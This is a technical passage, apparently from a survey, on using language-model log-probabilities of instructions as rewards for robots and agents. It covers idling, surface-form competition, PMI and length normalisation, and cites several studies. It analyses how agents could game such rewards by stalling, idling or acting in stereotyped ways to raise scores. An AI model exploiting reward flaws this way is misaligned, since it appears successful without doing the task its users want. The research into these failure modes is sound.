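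In the simplest version, maximum-likelihood training, the interface learns only to make the right instruction probable given a correct trajectory. The tests then alter the trajectory and keep the instruction:

- Reversed: the frames run from last to first.
- Frozen: one randomly chosen frame repeats for the length of the original.
- Spliced: a frame from another trajectory replaces one of the originals.
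- Wrong: a different trajectory, usually from another task, replaces the whole recording.

The average raw scores after maximum-likelihood training were:

| Task | Correct | Reversed | Frozen | Spliced | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gather matching objects | −0.80 | −1.18 | −1.14 | −7.03 | −37.49 |
| 2. Move an object, then its old neighbour | −3.60 | −5.95 | −6.59 | −18.19 | −63.92 |
| 3. Put one described object into another | −1.79 | −2.32 | −2.59 | −9.61 | −33.85 |
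| 4. Move an object twice, then put it back | −6.22 | −6.33 | −7.53 | −26.06 | −87.25 |
| 5. Put an object into a container | −4.56 | −5.72 | −7.16 | −15.21 | −37.85 |
| 6. Rotate an object | −4.10 | −4.08 | −4.12 | −11.24 | −34.83 |
| 7. Sweep an object past an obstacle | −1.84 | −2.22 | −2.72 | −21.45 | −99.06 |

The correct trajectory scores higher than the frozen one on every task, but the gap is only 0.34 nats on task 1 and 0.02 on the rotation task. The scoring model seems to rely mostly on which objects are present. On task 1, changing the colours named in the instruction lowered the score by 3.4 nats, ten times as much as removing all movement, and changing the textures lowered it by 11.3. A frozen recording also keeps the length of the original, which can reveal the task.

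Rotation is the clearest failure. Playing a rotation backwards turns the object the opposite way, so a model that could detect the turn should have given the reversed version a lower score. The reversed version instead scored slightly higher than the correct one. The instruction names an angle in multiples of 30 degrees, and guessing among twelve angles would lower the score by 2.5 nats, so guessing could account for much of the −4.10 score.

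The frozen frame on task 1 scored −1.14, which also beat the correct trajectories on all six other tasks, where the best score was −1.79. This comparison is weaker evidence about idling because the instructions differ in length and wording, and both affect the raw score.

### What the test implies for an agent that sometimes fails

Because these are averages of log scores, they fit straight into the earlier calculation:

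break-even success rate = (frozen − failed) / (correct − failed)

Lubana and colleagues didn't record failed attempts, so this calculation has to use the wrong trajectory instead. For task 1, the result is (−1.14 + 37.49) / (−0.80 + 37.49), or 99.1%. The lowest result for any task is 92.2%.

The wrong trajectory probably scores lower than a real failure would, because it usually shows different objects, whereas a robot that fails at its own table still has the right objects in view. If the spliced trajectory stands in for failure instead, the break-even rate ranges from 76% on task 5 to 99.7% on rotation. The frozen frame is also an imperfect stand-in for idling. It comes from a random point in a successful attempt, so it may show the job half done or finished, while a robot that never moved would show only the opening scene. Idling might therefore score lower than the table suggests. Still,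 with either substitute for failure, the break-even rate is far above the success rate an untrained agent could manage.

### Training on frozen frames

An obvious fix is to teach the scoring model that a motionless robot isn't doing the task. Lubana and colleagues tried this with contrastive training, pairing each correct trajectory with a negative version made by freezing a frame or reversing the order. They trained the interface to raise the instruction's probability given the correct trajectory and lower it given the negative one, and capped the negative term so it couldn't grow without bound.

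On task 1, this drove the frozen score from −1.14 to −44.30, at a cost of 0.72 nats to the correct trajectory. The break-even rates below use the wrong trajectory as the failed attempt:

| Task | Correct, contrastive | Frozen, contrastive | Break-even before | Break-even after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gather | −1.52 | −44.30 | 99.1% | 10.9% |
| 2. Neighbour | −6.42 | −64.60 | 95.0% | 7.7% |
| 3. Described objects | −3.11 | −22.52 | 97.5% | 24.7% |
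| 4. Put back | −9.71 | −10.08 | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| 5. Container | −6.55 | −19.33 | 92.2% | 54.8% |
| 6. Rotate | −4.65 | −4.68 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 7. Sweep | −4.38 | −11.53 | 99.1% | 94.3% |

Contrastive training works very well on the first three tasks but fails on task 4, rotation, where it narrowed the gap between correct and frozen behaviour from 1.31 nats to 0.37. The object in that task ends up where it began, so the first and last frames look much alike. The interface seems able to learn to penalise stillness only where it can already distinguish stillness from doing the task.

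Lubana and colleagues also tried a milder version, in which the interface learned to make the instruction probable given correct trajectories and, separately, to answer "True" or "False" when asked whether a trajectory solved its instruction. This changed the instruction's probability much less. The frozen trajectory's score on task 1 fell only to −2.28, and on rotation the frozen trajectory scored −4.88, just above the correct one at −4.92.

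In terms of the Jensen argument, contrastive training makes idling informative by turning it into evidence against the instruction. But the test trajectories are the same kinds as the training negatives, so the large gains don't show that the model would recognise other ways of achieving nothing. For example, a robot could wave its arm above the table without touching anything, which is just as uninformative about the task as sitting still but doesn't resemble a frozen frame.

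### When idling has a name

Idling can also become informative without special training if the scoring model has learned an instruction such as "wait" or "stay where you are". A motionless robot is then good evidence for that instruction, and therefore against other instructions.

Suppose the earlier instruction still has a prior of 0.5, and "wait" has a prior of 0.05. Agents told to wait always stay still, while agents given any other instruction stay still 1% of the time. If the robot stays still, Bayes' rule gives the original instruction a probability of 0.5 × 0.01 / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 0.084. The score for idling therefore falls from −0.69 to −2.48, and the break-even success rate falls from 87% to 47%.

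How much protection this gives depends on the training data. Robot demonstration datasets contain many examples of people picking things up, but probably few of someone being told to do nothing. Stillness is also weaker evidence for "wait" if robots often pause at the start of ordinary tasks. In the same example, if agents given other instructions stay still 20% of the time, the original instruction still has a probability of 0.417, and idling is nearly as attractive as before.

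### Tests of stalling since 2025

Lubana and colleagues did not train a policy, so their results show how an idle agent would score but not whether an agent would learn to idle. More recent work has trained robots with reward functions that can reward standing still, though these functions estimate task progress rather than the probability of the instruction.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, train a model to estimate progress, Φ, from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at completion. The simplest reward is the increase in Φ at each step. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, however, and adding up the discounted increases gives

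(1 − γ) · (Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + γ²Φ₃ + …) − Φ₀

So the agent does best by reaching high progress and staying there, even if it never finishes the task. Suppose a robot has a peg nearly in its hole, at Φ = 0.8, and a final push would either finish the task or knock the peg out, leaving Φ at 0.2 from then on. Pushing raises the expected score only if it works more than 75% of the time. This example doesn't involve the logarithm, but the agent faces the same choice between a safe middling score and a gamble.

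Tan and colleagues avoid this by giving the agent a reward of γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ at each step, plus a separate reward of 1 for completion. The progress terms then add up to −Φ₀ whatever the agent does, so only completion can make one policy better than another. On three real-robot tasks, the full system succeeded 85.0% of the time, compared with 41.3% without this form of reward, because the robot then learned to reach a "good-enough" state and stop.

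That is good evidence that a reward can teach a robot to stall. The remedy needs a separate signal that the task is complete, which Tan and colleagues get by checking whether estimated progress has reached 0.95. It would be harder to apply to the raw score, because no single cut-off would suit every instruction.

Progress models can also misjudge stillness. Many learn from successful demonstrations labelled with the fraction of time elapsed, so progress rises in every training example. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out that such a model may predict rising progress while the robot is stuck. They also object to negative examples like those Lubana and colleagues used, because repeating or reversing the frames of a successful demonstration can't produce failures that it never contained. Tan and colleagues' remedy is to add pairs of frames with almost no change in progress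 and label them as zero.

Nie and colleagues instead mark where progress stalls, falls or recovers in recordings of real robots. During a stall, training keeps the model's progress estimate close to its earlier level. If a failed attempt never gets any further, training penalises any estimate above the level already reached. A missed grasp doesn't count as lost progress unless the robot was already holding the object, so a robot that reaches for a cup and misses should score no worse than one that stayed idle.

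After 30 minutes of training on three precise insertion tasks, robots using this reward succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 37.8% for the best competing learned reward. The comparison covers the whole method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of handling stalls.

Standard tests of reward models could easily miss this problem. One common test measures how closely a model's score tracks elapsed time in videos of successful attempts. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave this test to a control that scores videos by elapsed time alone. It got a perfect 1.000, higher than every real model, though it would also give a motionless robot scores that rise steadily. In recordings where the robot lost progress or never finished, they found that nearly two thirds of the models they tested followed elapsed time more closely than the state of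 the task in most cases.

Their own benchmark of 1,117 real-robot videos includes robots that move without achieving anything, but it has no category for robots that don't move. Of the twelve earlier test sets they compare, only Suboptimal-Value-Bench has hesitation among its stated targets. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced this set of 800 imperfect trajectories, with human labels on the frames, in *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation*.

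## How competing descriptions split the probability

The probabilities of all complete instructions add up to 1, so an instruction can score badly because other strings also describe the trajectory well. This can lower the score of a robot that does its job. It also lowers the score of a motionless robot once the scoring model has learned the instruction "wait", which leaves less probability for every other instruction.

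### Whirlpool baths and bathtubs

Holtzman and colleagues call this surface-form competition. A surface form is one exact string of words, and many surface forms can express the same idea. In their example, a person who wants to submerge himself in water must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option. But a language model spreads its probability over every string it could write, and much of it goes to "bathtub", which isn't an option but is a more common way to express nearly the same idea. That can leave so little for "whirlpool bath" that it scores lower than "puddle". In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" first if the correct option is written as "U.S. of A."

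The same thing can happen to instructions. Suppose each instruction has a single meaning, m, which several wordings can express. Then

p(g | τ) = p(m | τ) · p(g | m, τ)

Here p(m | τ) is the probability that the agent's instruction had meaning m, however it was worded. The other factor, p(g | m, τ), is the wording share, the fraction of that probability that goes to the exact words of g. If the scoring model assigns 80% probability to the agent having been told to open the drawer, and half of that goes to the words "open the drawer", the instruction's probability is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and its raw score is −0.92.

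The raw score can't exceed the logarithm of the wording share, even when the scoring model assigns the instruction's meaning a probability of 1. With a wording share of 0.5, the maximum score is −0.69. With ten equally likely wordings, it is −2.30, so a system that keeps only trajectories scoring above −2 would reject every attempt at that task, including perfect ones.

### Paraphrases, other levels of detail and other actions

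A video of a robot opening a drawer could suggest several kinds of competing instruction:

- Paraphrases ask for the same thing in other words, such as "pull the drawer open".
- Descriptions at another level of detail can be just as true. "Grip the handle and pull" is narrower than "open the drawer", and "tidy up" is broader, if the robot opened the drawer to put something away.
- Some instructions describe something else that the robot also did, such as picking up a spoon.

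Paraphrases lower the wording share, while instructions with a different meaning, such as those at another level of detail or about other actions, lower p(m | τ). This happens even if all the instructions are true of the trajectory, because the scoring model estimates how likely each one is to be the single instruction the agent received. "Open the drawer" and "pick up the spoon" can both describe a video perfectly, but they can't both have a probability of 0.9.

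This can make a success score worse than a failure. Suppose three robots receive the instruction "open the drawer". One opens the drawer and stops. Another opens it just as far, then takes out a spoon and lays it beside a bowl. The last one pulls the drawer only halfway. With invented probabilities, the scores might be:

| | Opens drawer | Opens drawer, moves spoon | Opens drawer halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
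| Probability of "open the drawer" in any wording | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Probability of instructions at another level of detail | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Probability of instructions about something else | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Wording share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the exact instruction | 0.40 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| Raw score | −0.92 | −2.59 | −1.39 |

The robot that moved the spoon did everything the instruction asked, but it scores 1.67 nats below the robot that only opened the drawer and 1.20 nats below the one that failed.

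An agent can therefore raise its score by leaving out anything that suggests a different instruction and by doing the task in the usual way. If a robot whose gripper is full nudges the drawer open with its elbow, some of the probability goes to instructions that mention the elbow instead of the one it was given. In this sense the score favours stereotyped behaviour, because the highest-scoring trajectory is one with a single obvious description.

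The size of the penalty depends partly on whether the score includes the probability that the instruction ends where it does. "Open the drawer and take out the spoon" begins with the same words as "open the drawer", so the two instructions compete if the score for the shorter one includes the probability of ending after "drawer". Without that term, the longer instruction's probability counts towards the shorter one's score, and the robot that moved the spoon is penalised less.

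### When competition is evidence

Some of this penalty may be justified. *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (Fried, Andreas and Klein, 2017) gives an example from a simulated building, where the instruction is "walk along the blue carpet and you pass two objects". An ordinary instruction-following model passes two objects and carries on to a sofa, which is consistent with the instruction. A listener that considers how the speaker would describe each route would stop earlier, because someone who wanted the longer route would probably have said "go to the sofa".

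The raw score can support the same inference because descriptions of the same route compete for probability. Suppose speakers mention passing two objects in 20% of their descriptions of the shorter route, but in only 4% of their descriptions of the route to the sofa, because they usually just name the sofa. Given an instruction to pass two objects, the shorter route then scores 1.61 nats higher, although the instruction is literally true of both routes.

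Fried, Andreas and Klein used the reranking method that Speaker-Follower adopted a year later. They tested it on SAIL, a collection of human-written directions for navigating simulated hallways. Accuracy on single sentences rose by 3.2 or 4.8 points, depending on how the agent's starting direction was set. On complete sets of directions, it rose from 24.8% to 34.1% in one version of the test and from 13.5% to 24.5% in the other. On three tasks that involve rearranging objects, such as beakers of coloured liquid, the gains were 2.3, 1.8 and 0 points.

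Ten followers and ten speakers together followed 71.6% of single SAIL sentences correctly, compared with 68.5% for twenty followers, so the gains don't come merely from combining more networks. But the speakers add everything they learned about matching words to routes, and these results don't show how much of the gain comes from competing descriptions such as "go to the sofa".

The inference also depends on the speaker having been able to choose other words. If a script wrote the instructions from templates, it may have been unable to produce "go to the sofa", so the listener can learn nothing from the absence of that phrase. A general-purpose scoring model would still give the phrase some probability and score the longer route lower.

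An agent can carry out an instruction and also do something the speaker didn't want. If a robot told to "open the drawer" opens it and then puts a spoon on the table, the speaker probably didn't expect the spoon, but the robot has still opened the drawer. Whether the extra action should lower the robot's score depends on what the score is for.

Competition between wordings of the same meaning has no such value and only adds error to the score. For example, the score for "open the drawer" could fall just because the speaker could have said "pull the drawer open".

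### When the wording share cancels

The wording share depends mostly on the instruction, so it should largely cancel when a system compares trajectories under the same instruction. Holtzman and colleagues ran a similar comparison in text, using COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. In one question, GPT-3 has to complete "The bar closed because". It gives "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM", an equally good reason, about −20.

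Holtzman and colleagues then put the reason first, so the model scores the same words, about the bar closing, after each reason. The score is now about −12 after either reason. The fixed words correspond to an instruction, and the reasons correspond to different trajectories.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. If competition had been making the raw score less accurate, reversing the questions should have improved its accuracy. Across eight model sizes, accuracy rose for four, fell for three and stayed the same for one. With the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed sentences are sometimes less natural, which may hide a benefit, but these results only weakly support the view that competition is the main reason the raw score does badly.

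Cancellation also fails when the trajectory changes which words seem likely in the instruction. For example, a robot that jerks a drawer open makes "yank" more likely. The wording of an agent's written notes can have the same effect. If the notes mention "pulling the drawer open", the scoring model may assign more probability to that phrase and less to "open the drawer".

Subtracting the instruction prior removes the wording share too, provided the share is the same for every trajectory. The prior is then p(m) · p(g | m), so

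PMI(g; τ) = log p(m | τ) − log p(m)

Suppose p(m) is 0.01. The robot that only opened the drawer then has a PMI of log(0.80 / 0.01), or 4.38 nats, for any wording of the instruction. Its raw score would be −0.92 for "open the drawer", which has a wording share of 0.5, but −3.22 for a rare paraphrase with a share of 0.05. The robot that also moved the spoon has a PMI of 2.71 nats, which is 1.67 lower. PMI therefore corrects for paraphrases, but not for the lower score a robot gets when it also does something else.

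### Correcting for the prior in text

Most measurements of surface-form competition come from multiple-choice questions in text, where the question corresponds to the trajectory and the answer to the instruction. They apply to robots only by analogy. The arithmetic is the same, since both scores multiply token probabilities, but the size of the effect may differ. A scoring model trained on instructions from a few templates may assign nearly all the probability for each task to one wording, leaving little for the others. A general-purpose model trained on many wordings of the same request would probably split the probability much more.

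Holtzman and colleagues compared several scoring rules, including domain-conditional PMI, without training the models on the tasks. For CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, they estimated the prior with the short prompt "? the answer is:", with no question before it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the largest GPT-3. In the "prior only" column, the model picks the most likely answer after that short prompt. The per-token average divides the log-probability by the answer's length in tokens.

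| Test | Prior only | Raw score | Per-token average | Domain-conditional PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

Random guessing would get about 20% on CommonsenseQA and 25% on the others. The prior does worse than guessing on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so it tends to favour wrong answers and subtracting it helps. But subtracting it, as PMI does, removes useful information on ARC Easy and HellaSwag, where the prior does better than guessing.

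In HellaSwag, a language model wrote many of the endings, and the wrong ones are often odd in themselves. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the test measures whether an ending makes sense more than how well it follows from the passage. They found many stock phrases among the right answers in ARC Easy, such as one about ocean water evaporating and condensing to form clouds. PMI also did poorly with most model sizes on BoolQ, where every answer is "yes" or "no". The BoolQ questions were too hard for these models, and always choosing the more likely word was often the best strategy.

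With the largest GPT-3, domain-conditional PMI was best or tied for best on ten of the 16 tests, compared with three for the per-token average. That makes it a good default for this kind of question. But the results don't show how much of the gain comes from removing competition between wordings, because subtracting log p(g) removes the prior probability of the meaning as well as the wording share. The "prior only" figures suggest that the prior as a whole matters a lot.

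### Measuring the competition

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, try to measure surface-form competition directly. For each listed answer, they subtract the probability of the listed wording from the total probability of all the answer's wordings, then add up these differences.

Nobody can list every wording of an answer, so this sum is impossible to compute exactly. But it can't exceed the probability that falls outside the list. If M is the total probability of the listed answers, then

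0 ≤ competition ≤ 1 − M

This gives a simple test of whether competition could have changed the model's choice. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two most likely listed answers. Competition cannot have changed the choice if

1 − M < p₁ − p₂

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Only 0.10 remains for all other strings. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for that meaning would be 0.45, still below the 0.55 for "whirlpool bath".

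Free-form instructions are unlikely to pass this test. In the earlier example of a robot opening a drawer, "open the drawer" had a probability of 0.03 and "open the cupboard" about 0.001. The lead is about 0.029, while other descriptions share the remaining 0.969. The choice may well be right, but the test can't rule out that other wordings of "open the cupboard" have enough probability to reverse it.

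One remedy is to list the possible answers in the prompt, along with a few solved examples, so that the model puts more probability on those exact strings. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this with six models on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and MMLU. With two solved examples, competition between wordings could have changed at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' choices.

More probability on the listed answers didn't reliably mean more correct choices. For FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, the two rose together, with a rank correlation of 1.00 on every test. For OPT 30B, which was trained only to predict the next token, the correlation on CommonsenseQA was −0.91. Models trained only on next-token prediction often did best when the prompt contained just the question, perhaps because that format is closest to their training text.

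Wiegreffe and colleagues also separated the effect of showing the answers from that of showing the question. On MMLU, showing the answers without the question raised the answers' total probability from 0% to 67% on average, but changed accuracy by about 6 points. Showing the question raised the total by 3 points and accuracy by about 12. A model can learn which strings are allowed without learning which one is right, so a low total probability doesn't prove that the model ranks the answers badly.

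PMI improved accuracy whenever the prompt left out the possible answers. When the prompt listed them, PMI generally lowered accuracy for the strongest models, which did best with that kind of prompt. If the same holds for robot videos, the prior correction would be more useful when the scoring model is given only the trajectory than when it is also given a list of candidate instructions.

PMI also creates competition among the questions an answer could fit. It ranks answers by how probable they make the question, and an answer that suits thousands of questions can make each only slightly probable. Likewise, "tidy up" fits so many trajectories that it can't make any one of them very probable, so its PMI may be low even when tidying up is exactly what the agent did.

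### Rewards tied to one wording

Since 2025, several groups besides Kwiatkowski and colleagues have rewarded language models for reasoning that makes a reference answer more probable. These experiments show what can happen when a reward depends on one exact string, though none of them involved a robot.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, explain what such a reward measures. Suppose the model writes some reasoning, z, about a question, x, and then samples an answer, y. It gets a reward of 1 if y exactly matches the reference answer y*, and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is

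Σ p(y | x, z) · 1[y = y*] = p(y* | x, z)

where the sum is over all possible answers and the bracketed term is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Rewarding the probability of the reference answer is therefore the same, on average, as marking by exact match. This is ideal if only one string is correct. But if the reference is "8/5" and good reasoning leads the model to write "1.6", that probability counts as wrong.

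For short answers, one wording seems to be enough. Training with this reward raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 33.3% to 46.9%, compared with 47.0% when a separate model judged whether answers were equivalent. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that adding equivalent answers to this method helped only slightly.

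Split probability may be a bigger problem for instructions than for the reference answers in Zhou and colleagues' method. Their method leaves out reference answers longer than seven tokens, and short answers usually have few wordings. It also trains the model to produce the reference answer after good reasoning, so the model can learn the expected format, which a frozen scoring model can't do.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) used longer answers in *RLPR* and found that the likelihood of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities, was "overly sensitive to minor variations, such as synonyms". They therefore reward the mean of the token probabilities instead. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the mean only from 0.537 to 0.550.

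Using the whole answer's likelihood instead lowered accuracy from 55.4% to 33.5% on TheoremQA, a set of science questions, and from 56.5% to 34.2% on Minerva, a set of mathematics problems. The model scored higher before training, at 41.4% and 37.6%. Wording probably explains only part of the drop, because a long answer can contain an unlikely token for many other reasons.

The reward based on mean probability distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones quite well. Yu and colleagues asked people to mark answers as correct or incorrect, then checked how often the reward ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. On general questions, it did so about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model trained to check answers and 61% for a set of rules. Even so, Gupta and Joshi conclude that probability rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases.

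Two methods from 2026 try to fix this. One of them, *DARL*, encourages answers that differ from the reference but agree with it. It is more accurate than Yu and colleagues' method by 1.8 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 1.2 points on Minerva and 7.0 points on the 2024 AIME. However, AIME answers are whole numbers, so the wording of the final answer can hardly explain the gain there.

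*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) addresses differences in wording more directly. The model first gives its own answer, and the reward is the probability that it would then produce the reference answer. After writing "1.6", a model should assign a higher probability to "8/5", so the paraphrase earns credit. This resembles FLIP, which infers an instruction and compares it with the real one, but the comparison uses probabilities instead of shared words.

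Dependence on wording is most extreme in reward models that score a text by how much training has raised its log-probability. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained such models to prefer four responses that expressed agreement over four that expressed disagreement. The models ranked the original responses perfectly, but their accuracy on paraphrases was about 2%, where guessing would give 50%. Raising the probability of some words had apparently lowered the probability of other words with the same meaning. Models that computed the reward by applying one added layer to their internal representation of the whole response still got 100% on the paraphrases.

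The gap was much smaller with ordinary chatbot data. After training on a large set of human-style preferences, the log-probability models ranked 60.2% of reworded or translated responses correctly, against 66.5% for the models with the added layer. On mathematics and code, which were new to both, the log-probability models did better, with 72.0% against 62.1%. A frozen scoring model hasn't had this training, so the 2% figure is weak evidence about its raw score. The result is more relevant to speakers and critics that learn from trajectories paired with one description each, because their training also raises the probability of particular words.

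## How the length of instructions and trajectories changes the score

The raw score adds one log-probability for each token of the instruction. The scoring model takes the trajectory as context, so a longer trajectory adds no terms to the sum, although it can change the probabilities in it. When a system compares trajectories under the same instruction, the instruction's length can't affect the ranking, but the trajectories' lengths can.

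### Why longer instructions tend to score lower

Every log-probability is zero or negative, so adding a token can never raise the total. If the score leaves out the probability that the instruction ends, "open the drawer and take out the spoon" can never outscore "open the drawer" for any given trajectory, because its total includes the same terms plus those for the extra words. Between unrelated instructions, the shorter one only tends to score higher, since many predictable words can lower the total less than one surprising word.

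Suppose one instruction has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, and another has twelve, each with a probability of 0.7:

| | Two tokens at 0.3 | Twelve tokens at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | −2.41 | −4.28 |
| Per-token average | −1.20 | −0.36 |

The short instruction has the better raw score, even though the scoring model assigned a much higher probability to each token of the long one. Dividing each score by the instruction's number of tokens reverses the ranking.

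Most of this length effect is already in the instruction prior. The log prior is a sum over the same tokens, so it is usually lower for a long instruction. PMI subtracts the log prior, so a word that is equally predictable with and without the trajectory contributes nothing.

Averaging takes less computation than PMI because it needs no second pass through the model, but the result depends on how the text is split into tokens. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a guide from a research group that maintains software for testing language models, explains that two models can give every string the same probability and still have different per-token averages. In the first drawer example, "open the drawer" had a raw score of −3.51, or −1.17 per token. If another model splits "drawer" into two tokens, the same raw score becomes −0.88 per token. EleutherAI's software therefore divides by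 the number of bytes, which in plain English text is the number of characters, and gets −0.23 for both models.

Per-character averages reward long words. If "open the fridge" and "open the refrigerator" both have a raw score of −4, their per-character averages are −0.27 and −0.19.

Averaging can also reverse the bias. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that summed scores tend to penalise longer answers on multiple-choice tests, but that dividing by length often over-corrects and favours them. For example, if the first token of any instruction has a log-probability of −3 nats and each later token has one of −0.3, a three-token instruction scores −3.6 and a twelve-token one −6.3, but their per-token averages are −1.20 and −0.53. Adding 0.3 nats per token to the sums would bring both to −2.7, which removes the bias in this example. Oostermeijer's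 remedy computes each answer's probability under an explicit prior over answer length. It removes effects that grow in proportion to length, and it showed less length bias than either sums or averages.

### How averaging hides the word that matters

Suppose an agent is told to turn left. The short instruction is just "turn left", where "turn" has a probability of 0.5. The long instruction describes the whole corridor in 20 tokens, and the 19 tokens other than "left" each have a probability of 0.9. In both, "left" has a probability of 0.9 if the agent turns left and 0.02 if it turns right.

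| | Raw score | Per-token average |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction, turns left | −0.80 | −0.40 |
| Short instruction, turns right | −4.61 | −2.30 |
| Long instruction, turns left | −2.11 | −0.11 |
| Long instruction, turns right | −5.91 | −0.30 |

The wrong turn lowers the instruction's log-likelihood by 3.81 nats, whether the instruction is long or short. Averaging shrinks that drop to 0.19 for the long instruction, and the filler raises the average. A filter that kept every average above −0.35 would keep the agent that turned the wrong way under the long instruction and discard the one that followed the short instruction correctly.

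A threshold on the raw score would do better here, but it would fail for longer instructions, because even a correct attempt scores −4.21 when the instruction has 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. PMI works in both cases. If "left" has a probability of 0.45 without the trajectory and the other words are equally predictable either way, the PMI is 0.69 for a left turn and −3.11 for a right turn, however many other words there are.

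The shrinkage also matters when the score is added to another reward, as in Wang and colleagues' navigation system. Their per-word normalisation may mean taking the nth root of the instruction's probability, where n is the number of words. If so, and every word of a 29-word instruction has a probability of 0.5, lowering one word's probability to 0.05 reduces the score only from 0.50 to 0.46, a small change compared with the environment's reward of 1 for success.

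### Which rules change the ranking

Under one instruction, the number of tokens or characters is a constant, so dividing by it can't change which trajectory comes first. Taking the nth root of the product of the token probabilities can't either. This "normalised product" is the exponential of the per-token average, and it remains in use for comparing answers to different questions, for example in *LUMOS* (2026). Averaging the probabilities themselves is different:

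| Rule | Calculation | Ranks trajectories under one instruction as the raw score does? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum (raw score) | log p₁ + … + log pₙ | Yes |
| Per-token average | sum ÷ number of tokens | Yes |
| Per-character average | sum ÷ number of characters | Yes |
| Normalised product | (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | Yes |
| Mean probability | (p₁ + … + pₙ) ÷ n | Not always |

A constant that leaves the ranking unchanged can still affect training, because without normalisation a long instruction produces larger differences in reward and so larger updates. GRPO removes this effect too, since it divides by the spread of the group's rewards. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) accordingly uses the plain sum. It rewards a language model's reasoning by the log-probability of the correct answer and normalises within each group of attempts. With this reward alone, average accuracy on four general-knowledge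 tests was 36.4%, compared with 34.6% for a right-or-wrong reward. On seven mathematics and science tests, the two rewards tied at 31.5%.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues subtract the group's average reward but don't divide by its spread, so answer length still affected training. But across two models and two sets of mathematics problems, the choice between the sum and the per-token average usually made little difference. With 32 attempts per problem in training, accuracy differed by at most 0.8 points when the model gave its most likely answer. With four attempts, the largest gap was 2.2 points, in favour of the average, but accuracy with the sum varied by more than that between repeat runs. The answers were short, so normalising by length probably changed little.

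### Noise from the other words

A long instruction can make the score less reliable even when its length is fixed. Each token's probability varies a little between trajectories for reasons unrelated to the task, and these variations add up. The wrong turn lowers the score by 3.81 nats whether the instruction has 20 tokens or 200. If the log-probability of each token it doesn't affect varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the total noise is 2.2 nats for the 20-token instruction and 7.1 for the 200-token one. Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't help, because it shrinks the noise and the wrong turn's effect equally.

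Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, found this problem in text. They scored a model's reasoning by the probability of a reference answer, often hundreds of tokens long, but typically only 2–3% of those tokens changed much in probability depending on the reasoning. In one example, the model had to revise a paragraph after a reviewer's comments. In one attempt it worked out that a section had moved and adjusted the paragraph, while in another it gave up. The second attempt got the higher total score, largely because the first made the single token "2" less likely.

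Xu and colleagues show that after GRPO's normalisation, the influence of a few informative tokens in an answer of t tokens shrinks in proportion to 1/√t if the noise is independent across tokens, and 1/t if it is positively correlated. Their remedy gives more weight to tokens whose probability varies most across attempts at the same question. For the corridor instruction, that would favour "left" over "the". The remedy needs several attempts under one instruction, with turns in different directions, because if every agent turns right, the probability of "left" hardly varies and the word gets no special weight.

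### Averaging probabilities instead of logarithms

As a reward for reasoning, Yu and colleagues use the mean probability of the reference answer's tokens, because one unlikely word can dominate a product. Taking the nth root softens this effect but doesn't remove it, as their example shows:

| Token probabilities | Normalised product | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
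| 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

If the first token is unlikely only because the model would have used a synonym, the mean probability is a better guide than the average log-probability. On a log scale, a trivial change in the probability of a very improbable token can change the score by many nats. The mean probability also tracked the informative tokens better in Xu and colleagues' simulations.

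But the unlikely word may be the one that matters. Suppose the instruction is "open the drawer", and one video shows an arm opening a cupboard. The scoring model gives the three words probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05. In a second video the arm opens the drawer, but in an unusual way, and the probabilities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. The mean is higher for the cupboard video, at 0.62 to 0.57, while the product is higher for the drawer video, at 0.18 to 0.04.

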